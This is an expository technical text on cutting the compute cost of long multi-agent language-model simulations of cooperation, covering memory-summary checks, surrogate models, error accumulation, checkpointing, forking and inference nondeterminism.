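The designer can quiz agents to check what their summaries have preserved. At regular intervals, the designer pauses the run, asks each agent about past events, and scores the answers against the raw log. The designer then discards the questions and answers so that they don't remind agents of old quarrels. The questions should ask who did what to whom, whether anyone made amends, and how the agent knows. A few should ask about events that never happened, to catch invented memories. Both sides of a dispute can be questioned separately to check whether their accounts have become more alike than what each side witnessed would justify.

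The results are more useful when the designer sorts them by the age and type of the event. If agents remember 90% of favours from the first ten weeks but only 40% of betrayals, forgetting is pushing the society towards cooperation. With 40 questions of each type, this 50-point difference would be clear, because its standard error is about 9 points.

Testing memory with direct questions overstates how well it works in practice. When Zhu and colleagues replaced questions such as "Who is my nutritionist?" with a request to write that person an email, accuracy fell across the memory systems they tested. Some quiz items should therefore ask the agent to make a decision, such as choosing a partner for a risky trip when one candidate abandoned it on the previous trip.

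### Restoring the raw log for one decision

The most direct way to check whether a summary changes an agent's decisions is to repeat a single decision with the original record in place of the summary. Suppose Ana must decide in week 50 whether to lend Ben her boat. The designer calls the model 20 times with her summary and 20 times with the log entries behind it, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If she lends the boat in 18 of the first 20 calls and 10 of the second 20, the summary has made her more generous than the full entries would. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of 13.

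The choice of log entries can bias this check. Restoring only the entries about Ben's betrayal would draw attention to it, so the designer should include everything Ana witnessed that involved Ben, good and bad, along with some unrelated events from the same weeks. The entries should also use names instead of pronouns. One of Zhu and colleagues' assistants failed because its search returned a sentence beginning with "It", without the earlier line that showed whose app "it" was.

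The log should replace the summary, not supplement it. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna only the original passages that bore on a question, it answered wrongly at most 3% of the time. When they placed the same passages inside the rolling summary it had been using, its error rate rose to 13% by session 50. Running a decision both with the passages alone and with them inside the summary shows whether the summary only lacks information or misleads the agent.

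Ana's decision in week 50 also depends on 49 weeks of events that her earlier summaries influenced. Restoring the log corrects her memory of those events but can't show how they would have gone if she had remembered accurately all along. The check is therefore worth repeating at several points, starting soon after the first serious conflict, when the summary has had little time to affect later events.

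## Replacing language-model agents with cheaper models

A surrogate learns from a sample of the language model's answers and then makes decisions in its place, whereas summaries only shorten what the language model reads before each decision. Most of the computation happens before the run, so the saving grows with the horizon and the number of repeated runs. Suppose a designer collects 2,000 language-model decisions to fit a surrogate for the ten pairs of agents that meet weekly for ten years. Using the language model for every decision would take 10,400 calls, so the surrogate saves 81% of them. Twenty such runs would take 208,000 calls, and a surrogate fitted to the same 2,000 decisions would save 99%.

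The simplest surrogates reuse one answer for many similar agents, and the most compact are formulas with a few fitted parameters. All of them leave out something an agent might have considered, such as the wording of an apology, and in a long run the omission has more time to affect the results.

### Sharing answers among similar agents

In a large population, many agents would receive almost the same prompt. In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025) use this overlap to simulate 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. They sort residents into archetypes, groups whose members share every detail in the prompt, such as age band and income. For each archetype, they ask GPT-3.5 three times whether the person would go to work and treat the share of "yes" answers as a probability. The simulation then draws each resident's answer using that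 probability, so members of a group can act differently. About 400 queries cover one weekly decision for the whole city.

The archetypes forecast unemployment with a mean squared error of 24.6, compared with 41.1 for hand-written rules and 57.0 for 300 individually queried agents scaled up to represent the city. These errors measure differences from real-world data, so they don't show how closely the archetypes imitate a city in which the language model answers for every resident, which an experimenter replacing language-model agents needs to know.

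Three answers per archetype are also too few for most cooperation experiments. If an archetype cooperates 90% of the time, there is a 73% chance that all three answers are "cooperate", and the simulation then assumes it always cooperates. When agents retaliate permanently after a defection, this removes the accidental defections that would have ended cooperation.

The number of archetypes grows quickly once agents remember each other. One round with one partner has four possible outcomes, so five rounds have 1,024 histories. Querying each history three times for each of ten personality types would take 30,720 calls, about three times as many as the full-fidelity run in the example. Archetypes therefore suit decisions that depend on public conditions, such as a tax rate, better than decisions about a particular partner.

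Adaptive Prototype Simulation (*APS*; Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) queries the language model again in every round. It groups similar agents, queries a few representatives from each group, and gives every other agent a weighted mix of the nearest representatives' answers. APS always queries the most unusual agents directly. It also audits some of the remaining agents by asking the language model what they would have done. If audited agents choose an option 10 percentage points less often than the mix predicted, APS lowers its population estimate for that option accordingly. Groups with large errors receive more queries in the next round.

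The test simulated eight rounds of public opinion after a fictional chemical attack, with five possible answers per round. For 10 million agents, APS made 209,900 calls instead of 80 million, or 381 times fewer. In the final round, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from a full run with the same language model was 0.094, where 0 means the distributions are identical. With 10,000 agents, the divergence fell to 0.014, but APS made only 3.8 times fewer calls than the full run, and it would save almost none in a society of five or ten agents.

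Accurate totals can hide errors about individuals. In the run with 10 million agents, only 54% of them held the same answer in the final round as in the full run. The audits correct the reported totals but not the agents' states, which feed into later prompts. These errors may not matter for opinion polling, but cooperation often depends on who did what to whom. If half the agents have the wrong history, the program can report the right number of grudges but assign them to the wrong pairs.

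### Training a substitute on stored answers

Other surrogates learn from the language model before the run and then work without it. Light Society, the simulator with up to a billion agents, uses a small neural network trained on sampled conversations between an influential agent and a follower. The network predicts from both agents' profiles and opinions whether the follower will end up agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

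*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* compares versions of this network by their accuracy on individual decisions, measured by an F1 score with a maximum of 1. It also measures the gap between how often followers change their minds according to the network and according to the language model. On one topic, the version with the best F1 score, 0.843, had a gap of 7.1%. A version trained for longer had a slightly lower F1 score, 0.835, but a gap of only 2.5%.

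A surrogate for a cooperation experiment should be tested on more than how often it matches the language model's decisions. If the language model cooperates in 90% of decisions, a surrogate that always cooperates is right 90% of the time but never starts a feud. The designer should compare the surrogate's cooperation rate with the language model's separately after a betrayal, after an apology and in quiet periods, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall rate.

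Results for one task may not carry over to another. Zheng and colleagues adapted Light Society's surrogate to their chemical-attack scenario, where its divergence from the full run was 0.166 with 10,000 agents and 0.264 with 10 million. A different surrogate method reached a divergence of 0.017 with 10,000 agents and a matched budget of 15,500 calls, close to APS's 0.011, so the poor result doesn't apply to all trained surrogates.

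A lookup table can replace the language model if the situations are few enough to list. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) built one in *GenWorld* for 196,608 simulated residents of Higashihiroshima, Japan. They sorted residents and circumstances into broad categories and asked the language model Gemma 3 27B to score each possible activity from 0 to 10. They repeated this 10 to 30 times per situation, averaged the scores and converted them into probabilities. A lookup takes about half a microsecond. If 200,000 residents each made a decision every 15 minutes, the 19 million lookups for a simulated day would take about ten seconds.

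The paper acknowledges that it didn't compare the table's choices with fresh answers from the language model. Converting scores into probabilities is one possible source of error. A model that scores cooperation 9 and defection 3 might cooperate every time if asked to choose, but agents using the table would defect in a quarter of their decisions. For a cooperation experiment, it is safer to base the probabilities on how often the model chooses each action when asked.

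Decision models, a new class of AI models, need no fitting. They take a description of a situation and return a probability for each option, without generating text. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, estimate that simulating 10,000 agents over 50 periods would cost $3 to $9 with one of the cheapest decision models, compared with $25 to $70 with small language models and $400 to $600 with large ones.

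The paper compares decision models with people, not with language-model agents. In economic games, including a public goods game, the best decision models matched the full spread of human answers more closely than language models did, while language models were better at giving typical human answers. An experiment on how language-model agents cooperate needs a surrogate that matches those agents, and a decision model could match them less well than a language model does even if it matches people better.

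### Fitting a rule with twelve numbers

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) replaces each language-model agent with a formula with 2 to 12 fitted parameters. The main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which a GPT model decides each month whether each household works and how much it spends. Itkin rebuilt the economy in ordinary code so that it could run with either kind of agent.

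Before fitting anything, Itkin checked whether the result of interest depended on household behaviour. The EconAgent study had reported a correlation of −0.918 between unemployment and economic output, consistent with Okun's law. But output in this economy depends almost entirely on how many people work. When Itkin had every household decide whether to work by tossing a coin, the correlation was −0.998, stronger than with language models. Reproducing Okun's law is therefore no evidence that a surrogate behaves like a household, so Itkin rejected it as a test.

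The same screen is easy to run on a cooperation experiment. In GovSim's fishery, large catches would precede small stocks even if the agents chose their catches at random, so a surrogate shouldn't get credit for reproducing that relationship. A better test is whether agents reduce their catches after a warning, because random agents wouldn't.

The next step is to collect decisions. Itkin gave the language model DeepSeek the household prompts from EconAgent, with a range of economic conditions, and recorded its answers. A set of 3,000 decisions cost $0.44, and 6,000 cost $0.67.

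The surrogate consists of two formulas with six numbers each. The probability that a household works is

P(work) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅.

Three of the x values describe the household's situation, one is the interest rate, and one is a signal about prices across the economy. The w values are weights, fitted so that the formula matches the recorded decisions as closely as possible. Another formula of the same form gives the share of money the household spends. The fit never uses the economy-wide result, so that result can serve as a test.

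More data can't fix a formula that leaves out something important. Itkin found that one to two thousand decisions were enough when the formula included at least four of the features, but with fewer features the error stayed too high however many decisions were added. In a cooperation experiment, a formula without a term for past betrayals would have the same problem.

Itkin ran the fitted households at several population sizes and compared their Phillips curve, the tendency of wages to rise faster when unemployment is low, with EconAgent's. EconAgent had reported a correlation of −0.619. Itkin first fitted the formulas to a hand-written policy in which people work more when prices rise, and obtained −0.569. Fitting them to a policy without that feature produced almost no Phillips curve.

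When DeepSeek made the decisions, the correlation depended on the prompt. It was −0.73 when the prompt asked for reasoning and −0.43 when it didn't. Stronger wording about inflation changed these figures to −0.66 and +0.04, respectively. One of the reasoning versions came within about 0.05 of the published figure, but other models with the same prompt gave −0.78 and −0.84.

That near-match is weaker evidence than it seems, because EconAgent used a GPT model and the surrogate imitated DeepSeek. The difference between the two figures therefore reflects both the surrogate's error and the difference between the models. Under one of the prompts, the correlation also strengthened from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500, so the match depends partly on population size. Itkin acknowledges that the strongest test, reproducing a published figure with the model that produced it, has not yet been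 done.

### Predicting the error from what agents perceive

Itkin argues that how well an average agent can stand in for a population depends on what the agents perceive. When all agents react to the same public information, their individual differences tend to cancel, and the average agent's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. When each community has its own information, adding agents to the communities doesn't reduce the error, because all the agents in a community share the same mistake. When agents react only to their neighbours, the error depends on who is connected to whom.

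In Itkin's version of Smallville, which uses rules fitted to DeepSeek's answers, the spread of news about the Valentine's Day party depended on how many others each agent knew. The news reached about 7 of the 25 agents when each knew four others, about 19 when each knew ten, and all 25 when everyone could talk to everyone. Most cooperation experiments resemble Smallville more than EconAgent, because their agents deal with particular partners and remember them. These experiments also tend to be small, so individual differences are unlikely to cancel out.

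Itkin tested these predictions on the formulas fitted to DeepSeek by adding errors to what households perceived. All five predictions held for spending, but two failed for work. When each household misread the economy in its own way, the error in the work formula should have shrunk as the population grew, but it stayed at 0.018 from 100 households to 3,200. The error from mistakes shared within communities should have fallen to a quarter when the number of communities rose from 5 to 80, but it only roughly halved.

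Itkin's explanation, found afterwards, is that the work decision doesn't respond linearly to the economy. The same problem can arise with cooperation. Suppose agents cooperate if they believe that more than half of the others do. Half of them believe the share is 40%, and half believe it is 80%. The average belief is 60%, so a surrogate based on the average predicts that everyone cooperates, when only half do. Adding more agents with the same mix of beliefs doesn't correct the error.

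The fitted formula gives an advance estimate of this limit. If m is the average error caused by the formula and v is the variance of one agent's error, a larger population stops improving accuracy at around N = v/m². This was 29 households for the work formula and about 25,000 for the spending formula. The estimate is rough, since another method gave about 140 for work. Itkin also concedes that the public record doesn't prove the predictions came before the data, because both were added to the project's repository at the same time.

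Past interactions need their own terms in the formula. In a separate experiment, Itkin gave DeepSeek controlled histories of conversations and measured how its attitude changed after the latest one. If a is the agent's attitude now and p(t − k) is the position of the partner it met k conversations ago, the fitted rule is

change in attitude ≈ K(0)[p(t) − a] + K(1)[p(t − 1) − a] + K(2)[p(t − 2) − a] + …

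The weight K(0) was 0.27, so the latest conversation moved the agent 27% of the way towards its partner. Earlier conversations had 47% as much weight, concentrated in the most recent few. A separately fitted rule without memory had a weight of 0.415, so leaving out the past could make agents overreact to the latest event.

This suggests that a surrogate for opinions needs only a short memory. The result is weaker evidence about betrayal, because the experiment measured gradual shifts in attitude. One serious breach may affect a partnership for years, and a rule that averages over many ordinary conversations could miss that effect.

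### How errors grow over a long run

Most of the evidence for surrogates concerns population size rather than run length. Itkin's tests also mainly vary the number of agents.

| Surrogate | Largest population | Length of run | What the error was measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes (Chopra and colleagues) | 8.4 million | Forecasts of 16 weeks for infections and 80 weeks for unemployment | Real-world data |
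| APS (Zheng and colleagues) | 10 million | 8 rounds | A full run with the language model |
| Light Society's network | 1 billion | Up to 5,000 rounds | A language-model run with 10,000 agents |
| GenWorld's lookup table (Li and colleagues) | 196,608 | One day | Not compared with the language model |

Evidence that a surrogate is accurate with many agents doesn't show that it stays accurate over many rounds. Random errors by different agents partly cancel, but an error that repeats at every step can accumulate. Zheng and colleagues found no steady accumulation over eight rounds with 10,000 agents. The divergence peaked at 0.094 and ended at 0.015. Opinions in Light Society's 5,000-round runs settled into a stable pattern, but a surrogate can also settle into a stable pattern that is wrong.

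Itkin gives a general bound on accumulated error. Let ε be the largest error the surrogate makes in one step when it starts from the correct state. Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the surrogate can multiply an existing difference between two states. If the error so far is e(t), then

e(t + 1) ≤ ε + L × e(t).

Starting with no error, repeating this for T steps gives ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)), so

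e(T) ≤ ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

When L is exactly 1, the bound is εT. Suppose the observable is the cooperation rate, measured from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.01, or one percentage point. For ten years of monthly steps, T is 120.

| L | Largest possible error after 120 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 1.05 | 70 |

With L = 0.9, the cooperation rate can be off by at most 10 percentage points, however long the run. The other two bounds exceed 1, the largest error possible, so they are uninformative. With L = 1.05, the bound passes 1 after 37 months, and keeping it at 0.1 for the full ten years would require a one-step error about 700 times smaller. The real error may be far below the bound, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

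L can change within a single run. Itkin measured how strongly language models follow a majority when a group chooses between two options. Here m is the share that favours one option minus the share that favours the other. If everyone updates together, the next value of m is tanh(βm), an S-shaped curve whose slope at an even split is β. For DeepSeek, β was about 1.9, so a small difference in m near an even split almost doubles in one round. Once about 97% of the group agree, the slope is 0.2, so a small difference in m shrinks by four-fifths.

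Suppose agents follow the majority in this way when deciding whether to cooperate. At first, 51% cooperate in the full-fidelity run and 49% with the surrogate. After eight rounds, the figures are 96% and 4%, so an error of two percentage points has reversed the outcome. The same error would soon disappear if nearly everyone already cooperated.

A surrogate may be reliable during a long period of settled cooperation but unreliable for predicting whether or when that cooperation breaks down. A designer can estimate L with little compute by starting two surrogate runs with cooperation rates one percentage point apart and measuring the gap after one step. The designer needs to repeat this test at many cooperation rates, especially near those where institutions have collapsed before. Estimating ε requires comparing single steps of the surrogate with single steps of the language model.

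A surrogate that responds gradually may also miss a tipping point. Saxena and colleagues varied the wage gap between two job offers and found that language models tended to switch abruptly from one to the other, while people shifted gradually. If language-model agents also abandon cooperation abruptly when trust falls below some level, a gradual surrogate would make the society look more stable than it is.

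### Combining language models and surrogates

A hybrid run can use the language model for a few agents and surrogates for the rest. With 100 agents, using the language model for only ten removes 90% of the calls. Those ten might be the agents with the most connections, the ones who enforce the rules, or the ones involved in a dispute.

Light Society provides partial evidence that mixing surrogates with language models works. With 10,000 agents, surrogates made 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the decisions, and opinions followed similar paths in every case. But the program divided the decisions at random, so the experiment doesn't test whether central agents are the right ones to keep on the language model. APS keeps agents with unusual profiles, who are not necessarily influential. With the number of calls fixed at 12,300, querying these agents directly cut the divergence from 0.022 to 0.011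 and raised the share of matching answers from 59% to 66%.

Giving only central agents a language model can also make them look like leaders if no other agent can make a new argument. The designer can check this by giving the language model to ten randomly chosen agents in some runs. If influence moves with the language model instead of staying with the central positions, the apparent leadership is an artifact.

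The other kind of hybrid uses surrogates in quiet periods and the language model in crises. This resembles selective invocation, but with a surrogate in place of a simple default such as repeating the last action. It also fits the error bound, since the surrogate runs when small errors are likely to shrink. In the example with ten pairs, if crises take up a tenth of the weeks, a ten-year run needs 1,040 calls plus the 2,000 for fitting, a total 71% lower than for the full-fidelity run.

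The program needs a rule for switching between surrogates and the language model. It might switch to the language model when cooperation falls below 70% or someone breaks a major promise, and return to surrogates after eight weeks of cooperation above 80%. Using two thresholds prevents it from switching back and forth every week. But surrogates that never defect would never trigger the switch to the language model, so the program also needs to audit quiet weeks at random, as it does with skipped decisions in selective invocation.

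### Handing over between them

A surrogate records actions without reasons, so its log must be turned into a written history before a language-model agent can take over. Ordinary code should write this history from the log, in sentences such as "In the last 20 weeks, Ben repaid Ana 18 times and was late twice." It should not add that Ben was sorry or that Ana was angry, because no agent expressed either. As after a skipped stretch of time, each agent should receive only what it could have known, plus its own dated memories from before the surrogate took over.

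When a surrogate takes over from the language model, the program has to convert the agent's written memories into the surrogate's inputs. These might include the partner's last ten moves, the number of broken promises and any unpaid debt. Any other information is lost. For example, if Ana has decided to leave the fishing group next spring but the surrogate has no input for plans, she will stay. To prevent this, the program can store the plan as a dated event and return control to the language model on that date.

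A trial period makes switching to the surrogate safer. For several weeks before the switch, the surrogate predicts each decision while the language model still controls the agents. The designer compares how often the two disagree with how often repeated calls to the language model disagree with each other. If the first rate is much higher, the designer treats the crisis as ongoing and keeps the language model in control, even if the cooperation rate has recovered.

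The handover between the language model and the surrogate also needs testing. The designer can start several copies from one saved state, running some with the language model throughout and switching others briefly to the surrogate and back. If cooperation changes even when the surrogate controls the agents for only one week, the translation between words and numbers is a likely cause. These paired runs can also help correct the surrogate's remaining bias. If the underlying language model changes, the surrogate must be fitted again.

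### Artifacts of surrogate agents

A surrogate can choose only among the actions its designer provided. Language-model agents in a fishing simulation might invent a rota, a deposit scheme or a new excuse, but a formula that chooses between "cooperate" and "defect" can't. The simulated society may then seem to have stopped developing institutions only because its members can't propose any. A sign of this artifact is that the number of distinct proposals stops growing when surrogates take over. A short run using only language-model agents can indicate how many new proposals to expect.

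Surrogates also reduce variety, sometimes in ways that don't show up in averages. A surrogate that always picks the most likely action turns an agent that cooperates 90% of the time into one that always cooperates. Drawing actions at random with the right probability restores the average but can still lose lasting differences between agents. Suppose 80% of decisions are cooperative. Each agent might cooperate 80% of the time, or 80% of agents might always cooperate while the rest never do. Under permanent retaliation, a random pair from the first population has about a 1% chance of going ten weeks without a defection. In the second population, if it is large, 64% of random pairs cooperate indefinitely.

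The designer can detect this by comparing how much cooperation rates vary between agents in the surrogate run and in a full-fidelity run. Agreement between surrogate runs isn't enough, because they all share whatever errors the surrogate has learned. In Light Society, for example, the shares of opinions varied by less than 0.01% across five surrogate runs of a billion-agent simulation, but this didn't rule out shared errors.

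Situations missing from the training data cause a more sudden failure. Suppose the designer fits a formula to decisions made when the lake held between 60 and 100 tons of fish. The formula will still produce an answer at 10 tons, although the data don't show how the language model would react when fish were that scarce. For unlisted situations, GenWorld suggests falling back on a broader category or a cautious default. In its emergency test, the response followed a fixed rule, so all 1,000 residents were at home at 15:00, the same moment the warning sounded.

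The designer should record how far each situation in a run lies from the nearest one in the training data, and report the share of decisions that fall outside that data. The designer can then query the language model about those situations, add its answers to the training data and refit the surrogate. This may take several rounds, because a corrected surrogate can lead the society into states that the earlier version never reached. Training data from calm pilot runs is especially risky for studying institutional decay, because the decisions of interest come after the calm ends.

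In hybrid runs, language-model agents may learn to exploit partners that never adapt. None of the studies described here tests for this, but the payoffs show how it could happen. Suppose a surrogate retaliates only after two defections in a row. A partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns an average of 4 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation, while the surrogate averages 1.5. A language-model agent in the surrogate's place might notice the pattern after a few weeks and refuse to continue, but the surrogate would keep cooperating for ten years.

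A gap between what language-model agents earn from surrogates and what they earn from each other may mean that they treat surrogates differently, especially if the gap widens during the run. To test for this, the designer can pair the same agents with both kinds of partner, give the partners identical descriptions and histories, and have the surrogates send messages in the same format as the language-model partners. If defection rises only against surrogates, the experiment has measured how agents treat a predictable opponent.

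## Saving, branching and replaying a simulated society

Surrogates reduce the compute needed for new steps, while checkpoints let several runs share steps already simulated. Suppose a designer wants 20 versions of the last 20 steps of a 100-step run. Twenty complete runs would take 2,000 steps. Running the first 80 steps once, saving the society and starting 20 forks from there would take 80 + 20 × 20 = 480 steps, or 76% fewer.

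Forking saves a smaller share of tokens if agents reread their full history, because late steps then use the most tokens. The last 20 steps account for about 36% of the history tokens in a run, and forking reduces total history tokens by 61%.

The language model still makes every decision after the fork, so this technique adds no imitation error. Its main weaknesses are that checkpoints can be incomplete and that the forks all share the same past.

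### What a checkpoint must hold

| What to save | Example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| World state | Date, fish stock, debts, penalties | The fork starts under different conditions |
| Each agent's memory and prompt history | Summaries, raw log, when the agent last used each memory | Agents lose a quarrel or retrieve different memories |
| Pending events and messages | A fine due next week, an unread apology | The fine or apology disappears |
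| Harness counters | The fish stock at an agent's last call | A trigger fires at the wrong time |
| Random-number generators | The current position in each sequence as well as the seed | The weather from week 1 repeats after the fork |
| Model identifier and settings | Exact version, temperature, output limit, prompt templates | A different model or prompt takes over |

Wang, He and colleagues give a similar list in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) for tests in which software plays a customer or an approver. They record the starting world, the versions of all policies and contracts, and the events in order. For each simulated person, they also fix the model, prompt, memory and seed where these apply.

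A designer can test a checkpoint without using any tokens. The harness saves the society at step 80, builds the prompts for step 81 and stores them. It then restores the checkpoint, builds the step 81 prompts again and compares the two sets character by character. Any difference means the checkpoint is incomplete or the restore code has a bug. Because the test compares prompts, not answers, randomness in the model can't affect it.

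### How WhatIf saves and forks a run

*WhatIf*, the evacuation simulator, saves its 12,278 agents after set-up and after every completed round. A coarse snapshot contains their positions, states, decisions and group messages, along with the environment. A fuller record adds prompt histories, destinations, exposure counters and the tables that track where each group is heading. These records let a user view a past round or resume the simulation from it.

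To resume a saved run, the program first resets the data that all runs share, such as the navigation grid and the list of exits. Otherwise, an exit that a user closed in one run could stay closed in the next. The program then recreates the original agents and overwrites them with the saved values.

A fork gets its own record, with a pointer to the parent run and the number of the round where they split. The program copies the parent's snapshots and interventions up to that round, restores the full state if it exists, and continues. If only the coarse snapshot exists, the agents start in the right places but without their prompt histories, so a researcher should log which kind of restoration each fork used. During analysis, the parent pointers also show which runs share a past.

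The paper's list of saved items doesn't include the state of the random-number generators or the model's version. That matters little to planners testing evacuation plans in one afternoon, but in an experiment that takes months, a fork could continue with a different model from its parent.

### What checkpoints cost

*RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) measured the time and storage needed for checkpoints of coding agents working on 12 software problems. Saving took 4.38 seconds on average, restoring took 9.69 seconds, and a compressed checkpoint took up 13.94 megabytes. Each checkpoint held one agent's files and transcript, so these figures are only a rough guide to saving a society. At those rates, saving after each of 520 weekly steps would take 38 minutes and 7.2 gigabytes. Luo's year-long simulations of five agents took 33 to 40 hours to run, and 52 weekly checkpoints would have added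 less than four minutes.

The study also measured how much time checkpoints saved after a failure. One checkpoint saved 100 seconds per task compared with starting over. Adding a second checkpoint one step later saved no measurable time (−1.1 seconds), partly because the first step contained about three-quarters of the work. Someone who only wants protection against crashes might therefore create checkpoints rarely.

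Forking needs more frequent checkpoints than recovery does. Akewar and Ranjan describe recovery as "a re-derivation rather than a replay", because a restarted agent works the problem out again and may do so differently. That is fine for a coding agent if the program passes its tests. But if a society's only checkpoint is from week 50 and an interesting quarrel starts in week 70, rerunning those 20 weeks may never produce the quarrel.

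### Three meanings of replay

Papers use "replay" for three operations that give different guarantees.

Viewing the log shows what happened, as *WhatIf*'s frozen rounds do. It takes no model calls, but it can't show what would have happened under different conditions.

To rebuild a state, a designer starts from an earlier checkpoint and reruns the simulation's ordinary code with the recorded model answers and random draws. This uses no tokens and should reproduce the saved state exactly. If it doesn't, the record is missing something or the code has changed. A designer who keeps every answer can therefore save a checkpoint every ten steps and rebuild the steps in between.

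Rebuilding works only until the designer changes something. If Ben apologises in the new version of week 70, Ana's recorded reply still responds to his original message. Wang and colleagues describe the same limit for recordings of human decisions, which provide no evidence of how a person would have responded to anything else.

Regenerating the decisions means calling the model again from the restored state. Every fork depends on these new calls, which may not reproduce the original decisions even when nothing has changed.

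### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the answer should always be the same. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

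The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch can change the order in which it adds. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model outputs when two are almost equally likely, such as "cooperate" and "defect" in a cooperation experiment.

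Thinking Machines rewrote the low-level routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, a program for running models. This mode also accepts a seed for each request, so answers can be repeatable at temperatures above zero.

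According to *DiFR* (2025), these routines guarantee identical results only if the model, the serving program and the type of device stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change the answers. A designer who wants exact repetition should record the hardware in the checkpoint too.

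Prompt caching causes a problem specific to forks. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested 80 tool-using episodes, sending one request at a time at temperature zero. With caching off, repeated runs matched token for token in all ten combinations of model and software. With caching on, between 36% and 91% of episodes diverged from the uncached run, usually within the first few of about ten requests.

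A restored society normally starts with an empty cache, while the original run had a full one at the same step, so the two could diverge even if the checkpoint is perfect. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state each time, cached runs repeated exactly, although they still differed from uncached ones. A designer running a model locally can turn off cache reuse and accept the extra computation, or put the cache into the same state before each continuation. Either way, the designer should check the logs to confirm that the change took effect, because one program's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the cached data in place.

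None of this necessarily biases an average. On school mathematics problems in the same study, caching made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, but overall accuracy didn't detectably change. In most experiments, the practical problem is that nobody can regenerate a particular history. Users of a commercial provider can't control how it batches requests, so they should store every answer and treat each regenerated run as a new sample.

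### Twenty forks do not make twenty societies

Suppose the observable is the cooperation rate in the last 20 steps, measured from 0 to 1. By step 80, some societies have built up trust and others have not, and these differences between histories have a variance of 0.04. Forks from the same history also differ by chance, with a variance of 0.01. For H histories with m forks each, the variance of the overall mean is

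0.04/H + 0.01/(H × m).

| Design | Steps | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 history, 20 forks | 480 | 0.0405 | 20 points |
| 5 histories, 4 forks each | 800 | 0.0085 | 9 points |
| 8 complete runs | 800 | 0.00625 | 8 points |
| 20 complete runs | 2,000 | 0.0025 | 5 points |

With one history, extra forks hardly help, because they reduce only the smaller term. An analyst who treated the 20 forks as independent runs would calculate a variance of 0.01/20 = 0.0005 and report a standard error of 2.2 points, about nine times too small. The error becomes apparent when the forks agree closely with one another but a second history gives a clearly different result.

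Eight complete runs also beat five forked histories at the same cost. The number of forks per history that gives the most precise mean for a fixed number of steps is

m = √[(variance between forks ÷ variance between histories) × (steps before the fork ÷ steps after it)].

Here m is √(0.25 × 4) = 1, which means not forking. If the two variances were swapped, m would be 4. A small pilot with several histories and at least two forks from each can estimate both variances. A designer who wants the average over all societies should run new histories rather than more forks, unless chance after the fork matters a great deal.

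### Comparing a change with no change

Forks are much more useful for measuring the effect of a change, because both versions start from the same society. Suppose the designer wants to test whether an amnesty for old debts at step 80 raises cooperation, and applies it in ten of twenty forks. Differences between histories cancel, so the variance of the estimated effect is 0.01/10 + 0.01/10 = 0.002, which gives a standard error of 4.5 points. Matching that precision with separate societies would take 50 complete runs per condition, or 10,000 steps in total instead of 480.

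The estimate applies only to that society at that moment. An amnesty might help where many agents owe small sums but do harm where one agent has cheated everyone. If the true effect has a variance of 0.01 across histories, an estimate of the average effect from one history has a standard error of 11 points. Using five histories, each with two forks per condition, reduces the standard error to about 6 points and takes 800 steps.

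The comparison needs new forks without the amnesty because the original run provides only one such ending, and that run didn't go through the restoring process, which might itself change behaviour. Akewar and Ranjan also ran the two branches of each pair in random order, a sensible precaution when a provider's service may vary during the day. The same pairing can test a shortcut against a full-fidelity run or compare two versions of a model.

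Researchers can also use forks to find out which past events mattered, by altering each one and rerunning the society from that point. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, point out that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of events tested. In a 100-step run with ten agents that each decide once per step, testing every decision with ten forks would take about 500,000 steps. They trained a small model to predict which events would have the largest effects. On unfamiliar kinds of logs, it found 93% of the top five, compared with 45% for random choice. Their logs came mostly from question-answering and similar tasks, so the method would need testing on social histories.

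The measured effect also depends on how the researcher alters the event. Deleting Ben's insult can give a different result from replacing it with an apology, and neither result is the only correct measure of the insult's effect. A paper should state what, if anything, replaced the event.

### Why matched seeds help less over time

In ordinary simulations, researchers often give both versions the same random numbers, so that the same storm hits both societies in week 85. This removes some of the chance variation from the comparison. If the results of one fork from each condition each have a variance of 0.01 and have a correlation of r with each other, their difference has a variance of 0.02 × (1 − r). A correlation of 0.8 reduces this variance from 0.02 to 0.004.

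For a language model, the seed determines the random numbers used to pick tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a model call repeats only if its context, weights, decoding settings and numerical conditions also stay the same. An amnesty changes the context immediately. At first, the same random number may still select the same word in both versions, but once an agent adds a word in one version, each later number applies to a different place in the sentence. The replies then lead to different memories and prompts. If the correlation falls to 0.1, the variance is 0.018, only slightly lower than with unrelated seeds.

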